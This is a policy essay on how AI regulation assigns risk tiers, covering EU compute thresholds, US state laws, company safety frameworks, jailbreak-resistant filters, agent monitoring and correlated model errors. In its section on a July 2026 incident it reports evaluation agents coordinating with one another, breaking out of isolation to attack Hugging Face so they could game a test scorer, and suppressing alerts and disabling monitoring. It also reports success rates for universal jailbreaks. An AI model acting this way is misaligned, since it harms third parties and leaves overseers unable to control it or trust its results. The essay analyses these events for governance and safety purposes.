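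Lawmakers can also exempt small companies from the most expensive duties. The American Innovators Network argued that the June draft of SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The final law exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from independent audits until 2032. A business that provides a chatbot only to its own staff for work doesn't count as an operator. These exemptions save money, but a small company's chatbot can harm a child in the same way as a large company's.

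### Models that change after the assessment

Anyone who can download a model can train it further without knowing how the original developer built it, and the developer may never learn what they changed. Under the Commission's indicative test from 2025, a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Most companies that adapt a model use far less, so they don't meet this test.

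Computing power is a poor measure of how much a change to a model matters, since a small amount of extra training can remove the model's safeguards. More broadly, Meyers and colleagues expect thresholds based on computing power to become less reliable as developers get better at adapting models and at distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs.

Duties on systems cover some cases that duties on models miss. A company that adapts a model to rank applicants and sells the result is the provider of a high-risk system, however little computing power it used. Under the Act, a later change to a high-risk system already on the market is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Providers can therefore plan for routine updates in that assessment. In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems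 under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the chain.

California's SB 1119 counts any update that materially changes a chatbot's functionality or performance, regardless of computing power. This test is better in principle because it concerns what users will experience. But it is harder to apply, because a company has to measure performance to tell whether an update changed it.

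A start-up that licenses its model should stay on a fixed version for as long as the developer offers it, and its contract should require notice of any change to the model. It can then run the same 4,000 test applications on the new version and compare the shortlists before any employer uses it.

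## How is a tier set for a frontier model with several dangerous capabilities?

No listed use covers the assistant's biology function, so a tier that accounts for the danger of that function has to apply to the model or to the company that trained it. Lawmakers in the EU and three American states take this approach, choosing which models or developers to cover mainly by computing power and revenue. Under their own safety frameworks, developers test for each dangerous capability separately.

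### The European presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act puts the most advanced models in a tier called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site for the law, a model belongs in this tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

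Because capabilities are hard to measure before a model exists, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

*General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) lists four duties that the tier adds to the baseline ones for all general-purpose models. The provider must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

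A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), notification can be due before training ends, because companies plan their computing budgets in advance. The provider may argue that its model is exceptional and can't match the most advanced ones. But the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to leave the tier, so a model that could help someone make a weapon stays in it even if it reliably refuses to. By contrast, the draft guidelines on high-risk systems let a provider leave the high-risk tier by consistently excluding the risky uses.

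Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases to the public, so keeping a model in-house may not avoid the tier either.

The July 2026 amendment left the threshold at 10^25. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market, and fining providers up to the same maximum as for breaches of the high-risk rules (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

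### A model just under the line

For a language model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The factor of six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate the adjustments.

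DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives enough detail to try this on a real model. The Chinese company's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion for each token, so 49 billion is the better figure to use. The company trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24

That is 3% below the European threshold. The guidelines allow a 30% error in a provider's estimate, so this calculation can't show whether the model is above or below it.

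It also covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage. DeepSeek then trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, and taught a single model to imitate them, a process called distillation. The European Commission counts the computing power used for fine-tuning and for generating private training data, including samples that the developer discards. It doesn't require providers to count the computing power that went into the "parent" models from which another model learns, so much of the specialist training might fall outside the total. The remaining steps would have to add only about 3% to put V4-Pro over the threshold, so its tier could depend on the rule for counting distillation.

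### What the Commission can consider instead

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold by applying Annex XIII of the Act. The text in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy has seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing power used in training, or related measures such as cost and energy
- the kinds of input and output, for example biological sequences
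- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end users

Autonomy or tool use can decide the tier of a model behind AI agents, according to the AI Act Service Desk. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* explains that a provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and that the Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier.

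These criteria are broader than computing power, but they still classify the model as a whole. A model can enter the tier because of its reach, its autonomy or its skill in biology, and its provider has the same four duties in each case. The provider has to work out which dangers are serious. The EU's voluntary code of practice helps by listing four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

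### Is computing power a good proxy?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the most suitable measure for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny. A study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, gives several reasons. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to check it. It also rises with cost, so the rules fall on companies that can afford them. (Heim co-wrote both works, so they aren't independent of each other.)

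The link between compute and capability has weakened, though, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. Developers now get large gains by letting a model reason for longer when it answers, which doesn't add to its training compute. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at coding. It was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* raises the further worry that compute thresholds favour particular technologies and business models.

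Defenders reply that a threshold is only needed for deciding whom to look at first. Erben and colleagues would use it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and would adjust it regularly instead of tying it to a fixed level of ability. Lawmakers seem to have intended something similar, since the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes an "initial threshold" that the EU should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks.

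That reply is fairly convincing for a first filter, particularly when the evaluation unit has 36 people. It doesn't help with choosing safeguards, because the number of operations doesn't indicate whether a model is better at hacking or at biology. It also depends on someone regularly adjusting the threshold, which the Commission hasn't done yet.

### The American triggers

The American state laws also start from computing power, but their threshold of 10^26 is ten times as high. It comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Smith and colleagues compare with the European rule. President Trump has since revoked the order, but the state laws still use its threshold.

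California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. A developer becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

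New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's definitions closely, and it uses the same revenue threshold. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also targets large frontier developers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

| Law | Who is covered | What follows |
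|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Reports on new models; incident reports, normally within 15 days |
| California SB 53, upper level | The same, with revenue above $500 million | Also a published safety framework that the company must follow |
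| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028, among other duties |

By the estimate above, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used less than a tenth of the computing power that would bring its developer under the Californian law. DeepSeek-AI puts the model's reasoning three to six months behind the frontier, so the law's threshold can exclude models nearly as capable as those it is meant to cover.

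The revenue test exempts academic labs and small companies from the heavier duties. It could also exempt a start-up that had raised billions of dollars and trained a very powerful model but sold nothing, because revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a company's research is.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of using the model as the trigger for regulation. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. That would include the well-funded start-up. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

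They argue in part that a compute threshold raises awkward questions, such as whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, or whether a new model inherits covered status if it is built on a more efficient design that a covered model invented. Each state could answer differently, and companies would have reason to keep their compute totals just below the threshold. A company's spending is easier to track and changes more slowly than its technology.

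They also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival steal the secret of a new training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might run hundreds of small models as a team, even though none would reach a threshold alone. Two models could also be dangerous in combination, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent without sensitive knowledge of biology and the other is weaker but has that knowledge.

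Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where regulators supervise the institution because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators can start with the product because a medicine doesn't change after it leaves the factory. An AI model that its developer updates and monitors every day is more like a bank's product.

Companies could try to evade a spending threshold by splitting their research among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that any attempt would be obvious.

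Their proposal is weaker against dangerous models from smaller companies. If the ability to help make a biological weapon spread to cheap models, a law covering only companies that spend heavily would miss most of them. They acknowledge that they have no very good answer to this, beyond arguing that the leading firms would still need special oversight and that governments should invest heavily in defences.

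Lawmakers have mixed the two approaches. California identifies a developer by its model and sets the developer's duties by revenue. The EU starts from the model, but its code of practice also requires signatories to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step.

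### Thresholds in company frameworks

None of these laws specifies how good at biology a model has to be before it needs stronger safeguards. Developers decide that themselves, in frameworks that set capability thresholds for each danger. The table gives the main thresholds from the versions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025.

| Framework | Danger | Threshold for stronger safeguards |
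|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | CBRN weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use one |
| | AI research | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat |
| | Cybersecurity | Removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks |
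| | AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks | Helps attackers enough to add severe expected harm |
| | Harmful manipulation | Can change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm |
| | AI research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates the work of a research team |

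Anthropic and OpenAI also set higher thresholds. Anthropic's second CBRN threshold covers models that could help moderately resourced states with their weapons programmes. OpenAI calls the levels in the table "High", and its higher "Critical" level requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Google DeepMind's approach to models that might undermine human control is more exploratory.

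The companies revise these documents often. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

### Which safeguards can stop at one domain?

When a model crosses a threshold for biology, developers can limit some safeguards to that domain rather than needlessly restrict unrelated uses such as drafting email. They can train the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, run a filter to detect such requests, ban accounts that keep making them, or give fuller access only to vetted researchers.

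Security for the model's weights, the file of learned parameters, can't be limited to one domain, because a thief who copies the file gets every function and can remove the refusals with some extra training. The same is true of controls on which employees can access the weights. If the model itself might deceive people or sabotage its developer's work, monitoring also has to cover every task it performs, because it could do either while writing ordinary code.

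The 2025 frameworks reflect this division. OpenAI calls for both safeguards against misuse and stronger security when a model reaches its High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, but only for stronger security when a model reaches High in self-improvement. Google DeepMind recommends its strictest security for a model that could automate AI research, even if the model has no special skill with weapons.

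Security for the model's weights therefore follows something close to the highest-risk rule, since the most demanding threshold sets the level of protection for the whole file. The usual objection to that rule, that it burdens harmless functions, is much weaker here because the same security measures cover every function, and a customer who only wants help with an email will never notice them.

### A biological threshold in 2025

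Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its third safety level, which no earlier Claude model had needed. The company applied these safeguards as a precaution because the model had improved enough on biology tests that it could no longer rule out that the model crossed the CBRN threshold, though it had not established this. It ruled out the higher CBRN threshold and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for automating research.

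The safeguards against misuse were narrow, and Anthropic expected them to affect very few ordinary requests. They included filters that monitored conversations in real time for help with CBRN weapons. The security measures covered the whole model. One limited how fast data could leave the computers holding the weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy them and staff would be more likely to notice.

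OpenAI did the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated it as High for biological and chemical risk, also as a precaution, but not for cybersecurity or self-improvement. A quick filter checked whether a conversation concerned biology. If it did, a slower reasoning model, which most users never reached, judged whether the content was dangerous.

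In both cases, a single model had different tiers for different dangers. This worked because biology is a fairly recognisable subject and few ordinary users need its most sensitive parts.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Hacking was harder to handle this way. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally, citing a leap in its ability to hack. The company gave it to selected organisations to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The research group Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was less clear.

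The restriction applied to every function, so a company outside the programme couldn't use the model even for email, which had nothing to do with the danger. According to the model's system card, the decision did not stem from the requirements of Anthropic's scaling policy. Anthropic therefore chose the most drastic safeguard in this case on its own judgement, not because a published threshold required it.

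On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Fable 5 handled most tasks itself, but its safeguards sent certain sensitive requests to a weaker, less dangerous model.

This assigns tiers by function within a product, which is close to what layered duties would require. The subject of each request determines the level of capability available, and harmless functions still use the full model. It is also less restrictive than a refusal, since someone with an innocent question still gets an answer.

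However, routing assigns a tier to each request rather than to each of the model's functions, and the filter may misclassify what the user is trying to do. The strong model's weights still contain all its abilities, whichever requests it receives, so they need the same protection as before. Routing also would not change a model's status under the AI Act, because the Commission disregards safeguards when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

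### How well does such gating hold?

This kind of gating depends on recognising dangerous requests, which attackers work hard to disguise. The best public figures come from automated tests that Anthropic ran in early 2025 on its filters for CBRN questions. Attempts to get round the model's safeguards succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by less than half a percentage point.

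The filters greatly reduced the number of successes, but when Anthropic then invited the public to try to get past them, four participants did so on all eight test questions within a week. One of the four had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question.

Outside testers have found much the same. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that finding them was taking more effort. Experts needed about ten minutes to bypass one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to bypass those of a model released six months later.

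Needing seven hours of expert work would stop a casual user and probably most novices, who are the people the lower biological thresholds concern. It would not stop a skilled team with time to spare. These results also come from filters that block requests. A router like Fable 5's must also recognize dangerous requests, but Anthropic's earlier figures don't measure how well it withstands attempts to get around it.

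Access is probably harder to restrict in cybersecurity, because an engineer looking for a flaw in her own company's software and a criminal trying to break into it can make exactly the same request. Checking who the user is, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, solves this problem only for the organisations the developer has time to vet.

### Should companies set their own thresholds?

The obvious criticism of the frameworks is that the same company writes the threshold, can change it, runs the tests, interprets the results and profits from the release. OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. TIME reported that Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped an earlier pledge not to train a model unless the company could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

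Companies can reply that a safeguard does little good if only one developer adopts it and rivals release equally dangerous models, which is especially true for weapons information. But every company could give the same reason, and then none would adopt the safeguard. A better defence is that developers know their models. They also sometimes apply burdensome safeguards before the evidence is conclusive, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent.

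A government could write the capability thresholds into law instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this could discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring new duties. They also note that experts still disagree about how to measure some of these abilities, and that a model may acquire them during training, when they are hardest to assess.

As a compromise, California lets large developers choose their own thresholds but requires them to publish and follow them. A company could still comply by writing a weak framework and following it. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, which should make it harder for developers to misreport test results.

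## What is missed when each function is judged alone?

A provider could test an assistant's file search and its email function separately, find both safe, and still sell a product that emails confidential files to strangers. This is interaction risk, meaning harm that appears only when functions are joined. The earlier comparison of the three rules left it out by adding up four functions as if they never affected one another. A fuller sum looks like this:

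H = Σ hᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼ + …

H is the system's total expected harm, hᵢ is the expected harm from function i alone, and hᵢⱼ is the extra harm from combining functions i and j. The dots stand for the terms for combinations of three or more functions. An interaction term can be negative, for example when one function catches another's mistakes.

Suppose a regulator accepts any function, and any product, that is expected to leak at most two confidential records to outsiders a year. The limit is invented.

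| | Uses a year | Chance of a leak per use | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| File search alone | 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.5 |
| Email alone | 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.5 |
| Extra harm when one task uses both | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| Both functions in one product | | | 6 |

Each function passes easily on its own, and their separate harms add up to only half the limit. But the product that joins them causes three times the permitted harm. A safeguard that stopped at least 80% of the extra leaks would bring the product within the limit, but testing the functions separately would not show that one is needed.

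Testing every combination isn't realistic either. Four functions make six pairs, and the 24 topics in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT messages would make 276. The FDA has a narrower problem because it asks only whether other functions impair the device function under review.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

AI agents make interaction risk much more pressing because they combine functions on their own. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent told to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer records, reads some emails, saves the data to a file and sends the summary, but the message also contains raw customer data. A safety check that looked at each step separately would probably approve all of them.

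The researchers ran an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 357 times across 40 simulated tasks. The rate of violations depended heavily on the kind of task. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, compared with six of the 157 runs of system administration and debugging tasks.

They then compared several monitors on 72 runs, 38 of which contained a violation. A language model that judged each step alone caught 20 of the 38 and wrongly flagged 13 of the 34 safe runs. Given the three latest steps, it caught 22 but raised more false alarms. A monitor that tracked what the agent had already accessed and done caught 36 and raised four false alarms.

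That comparison is biased towards the last monitor, which uses the same rules that the researchers used to label the runs. The rules also can't check an email's contents, so they might count a properly cleaned summary as a leak. Still, no monitor can recognise this kind of leak without a record of what the agent has read.

*AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, describes sequences of individually acceptable steps as often the main safety risk. Results from *SABER* suggest that this is slightly overstated. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 716 tasks in simulated software projects and judged each run by the model's actions and the final state of the project. They excluded runs in which the model simply failed or refused without good reason. Harm that took several coordinated steps appeared in 5.7% of the remaining runs for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.6%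 for DeepSeek-R1, the lowest and highest rates among the models. Such runs made up about a tenth of Opus 4.6's harmful runs and under half of DeepSeek-R1's, so checking individual steps is still worthwhile.

Hu and colleagues also included 186 tasks with an innocent request and no attacker. The models did harm in 68% of the runs that counted, typically by taking a risky shortcut when a safer route existed. This shows that an agent's stated task can be a poor guide to its risk. The rates don't predict everyday use, because the researchers designed the tasks around hazards and developers have since released newer models.

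The European Commission's draft guidelines already consider an agent's linked actions together when they serve a high-risk purpose. Sharing customer feedback is not a high-risk purpose, so that provision would not cover the leak in the first example.

### One flaw in many products

Functions can also be connected because they depend on the same model, even if they are never used for the same task. A flaw in that model may affect every product built on it at once.

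Suppose ten products each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the expected number of failures is 0.1, and the chance that all ten products fail is practically zero. If one shared flaw causes all the failures, the expected number is still 0.1, but there is a 1% chance that all ten fail together. Correlation alone does not increase expected harm. The interaction term becomes positive when failing together is worse than failing separately, as when a hospital's backup tool has the same fault as its main one.

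In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

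Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. Two of Meta's Llama models did so 97% of the time. One appears to extend the other's line to images, so this pair is about as close as the study comes to testing two products with a common base. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

The random baseline is open to question. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how independent models are expected to behave and on which models and questions are included. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more than a third of the time. This weakens the 60% figure as a measure of shared flaws, but it doesn't explain why models from the same company agree more.

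Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 models to rate CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a mixture of language models, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model in the same way, they would all reject the same 75%.

Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and some applicants benefited from a shared model. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates had more offers to choose from. But the firms did worst under that arrangement because they were less likely to hire the best applicants.

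One answer to shared flaws is to combine models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that combining many algorithms into one system can work at least as well as using them separately, and often better. But the benefit is smaller when the algorithms make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and a majority vote of five achieved less than half the reliability gain it would have with independent errors.

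These studies compare models on the same kind of task. They don't test whether a flaw in applicant ranking also affects drug doses, so it is much less certain how far a flaw spreads between functions. A regulator has reason to look for flaws that affect several functions, but can't yet assume that a failure in one function will appear in all the others.

### The July 2026 incident

Some harm comes from behaviour outside any function that anyone intended. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two of the investigators work for METR, which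 evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The investigators examined the agents' written reasoning and messages, and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make cheating pass as a proper solution. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope.

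OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. This didn't raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer lacked the check they were trying to get past.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it.

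California sued OpenAI in November, arguing that its practices were a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the company's reply that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of other cases of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. The reply therefore has some support, but it does little to defend OpenAI's safeguards.

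Probably no function-based rule would have put this activity in a high tier. The agents' assigned function was to solve security exercises, which is not a listed use under the AI Act. The highest-risk rule and the dominant-function rule would both have given the lowest tier, or none, because the main model wasn't on the market. Duties for each function would have added no requirements. Only duties on the model or its developer could have applied, and only if they covered models in internal use.

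A company framework that tests for hacking ability would have come closer to assigning the right tier. But OpenAI ran these evaluations to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they needed, so it used lighter safeguards than in its public products, and the harm happened before the test results could determine the tier.

The formula therefore needs an additional term to cover harm outside the listed functions. A regulator can't cover this harm by adding a fifth function called "breaking into other companies", because no provider would declare it.

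### What incident records show

One could reasonably argue that all this is a distraction, because most recorded harm comes from uses that are easy to identify. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups them as follows.

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
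| Political influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal, news and other formal records | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or similar risks | 11 |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public-sector power and automated institutional decisions | 8 |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 |

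Only 7% of the incidents are in the agents and cybersecurity group, and some of those also involve a familiar use, such as making phishing sites. The figures for 2025 look similar. TechRound reports that deepfakes accounted for 179 of the 346 incidents logged that year.

Classifying harm by use also lets people link past incidents to present deployments and act before the harm happens again, as *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) points out. A company about to launch a recruitment tool can learn more from earlier failures in recruitment than from a general warning about interactions.

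But a use can be easy to name and still fall outside the stricter tiers. MIT publishes an automated classification of the whole database by the AI Act's risk levels. It puts 5% of incidents in the banned tier and 26% in the high-risk tier, leaving 69% outside both.

The records are also a poor measure of interaction risk. Atherton warns that the counts partly reflect what he chose to research and don't measure how often harm occurs. The Hugging Face break-in and a scam that used a fake picture of a missing puppy each count as one entry. Only 2% of the incidents in MIT's classification happened before deployment, which may mean that internal testing is safe or that companies rarely report what goes wrong there. An applicant rejected by 20 employers has no way of knowing that they all used the same model, so that kind of harm is harder to record than a deepfake, which a journalist can recognise.

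The data support spending most ordinary inspection time on known uses. They don't support leaving everything else without any duties.

### Duties for the whole system

A test of how well an assistant ranks applicants can cover the ranking function alone, but the duty to test complete tasks has to apply to the whole system, with its tools connected and its usual permissions switched on. The company that connects the tools should run these tests, and that may be an employer that links an assistant to its own files. It doesn't have to test all 276 pairs. The results in *SafetyDrift* suggest starting with agents that can both read sensitive material and send information out, and requiring a person's approval before they send it.

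Monitoring also has to follow whole tasks, and groups of agents where they can affect one another. Someone must have the authority to stop a run and clear instructions on when to do so, because an alert achieves little if staff let the evaluation continue. The monitor must also be protected from interference by the agents. According to Boone's description of California's complaint, OpenAI had found that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Monitoring every task reduces privacy, since software would be reading people's ordinary emails, so the closest monitoring should be for agents with powerful combinations of tools.

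The developer should be responsible for containing and securing the model as a whole, starting before release. After the July incident, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter internet restrictions and stricter control of access to model weights. A developer can take all of these measures without knowing what customers will use the model for.

Because products built on the same model can share its flaws, a developer that finds a serious fault should have a duty to tell every company it supplies with that model, and those companies should report faults back. Each provider would therefore need to record which model version each of its products uses. For models that anyone can download, a public notice may be the best the developer can do.

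Developers should report serious incidents even when they happen in internal tests and involve no intended function. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. If a reporting form first asked for the product's intended purpose, a developer reporting the July attack would have had no good answer.

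## Which parts of the combination-product approach carry over to frontier models?

A developer that reports an incident like the July attack also has to know which authority should receive the report. The FDA decides this early for a combination product, often before anyone has tried it on a patient, and most of the duties for each part still apply. Much of this could work for AI, but the FDA reviews a product with known parts before anyone can buy it, while a frontier model usually reaches the public without known parts or a review.

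Five features of the FDA's system look worth keeping.

| Feature | AI counterpart | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of lead doesn't decide the duties | One authority handles the file, and each function keeps its duties | Mostly, in the EU |
| Early binding ruling with a deadline | A provider learns before launch who will supervise its system | No |
| Tie-break by the most significant safety question | The authority that knows most about the hardest danger leads | No |
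| Duties for each part | Duties on the model, plus duties on each risky function | Partly, in the EU |
| Mandatory consultation | The lead must ask the medical regulator about medical functions, and so on | Partly, in the EU |

### How well each feature transfers

Choosing the lead regulator separately from the duties is the easiest feature to copy, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to medicine. The EU already does this, but the amended AI Act allows the Commission to limit some high-risk duties for regulated products if product law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. A product's legal category could then affect which law its duties come from, though the overall level of protection must not fall.

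An early ruling would be a bigger change. Under the AI Act, a provider decides for itself whether its system is high-risk, and may learn it was wrong only when an authority investigates. The closest thing to early advice is a regulatory sandbox, in which a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with an authority. Every member state must have access to one by August 2027. The AI Office may set up another for the systems it supervises, but smaller companies get priority there, so a frontier developer could have to wait.

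If the FDA misses its 60-day deadline, the company's recommendation stands by default. That rule is reasonable for choosing a lead office, but it would be dangerous for deciding which duties a company has, because an overworked office would in effect let companies pick their own tier.

General-purpose assistants have no primary action, so the tie-break, which is an exception at the FDA, would become the normal rule for them. Because the tie-break considers precedent before the safety question, the first decision about an assistant would probably determine the lead for nearly all later assistants, so it would need more care than a routine assignment.

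Duties for each part carry over less completely. The EU is moving towards something like the FDA's combined quality systems. A provider whose product already needs a quality system under product law can include the AI Act's requirements in that system. By August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on combining the two. Combining them saves paperwork, but someone still has to identify which part each extra duty applies to.

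### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

The best-known writing on drug-style regulation of AI is mostly about whether a regulator should approve AI before sale, and much less about products that fall under several sets of rules. It still helps show which of the FDA's methods depend on such approval.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposed applying principles from the FDA's oversight of high-risk medical devices to foundation models, according to Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons*. The AI Now Institute (2024) was more cautious. It thought the FDA's approach translates best to a finished application, where a regulator can check whether the product is safe and works. For the underlying model, it thought identifying all the possible harms in advance might be intractable, and suggested that financial regulation might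 be a better guide.

Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) also warned against simply copying the FDA's approach, partly because the product is hard to define and the harms are very uncertain. *Certified Safe* (2024) nevertheless urged governments to seriously consider approval for frontier models, after some necessary preparation.

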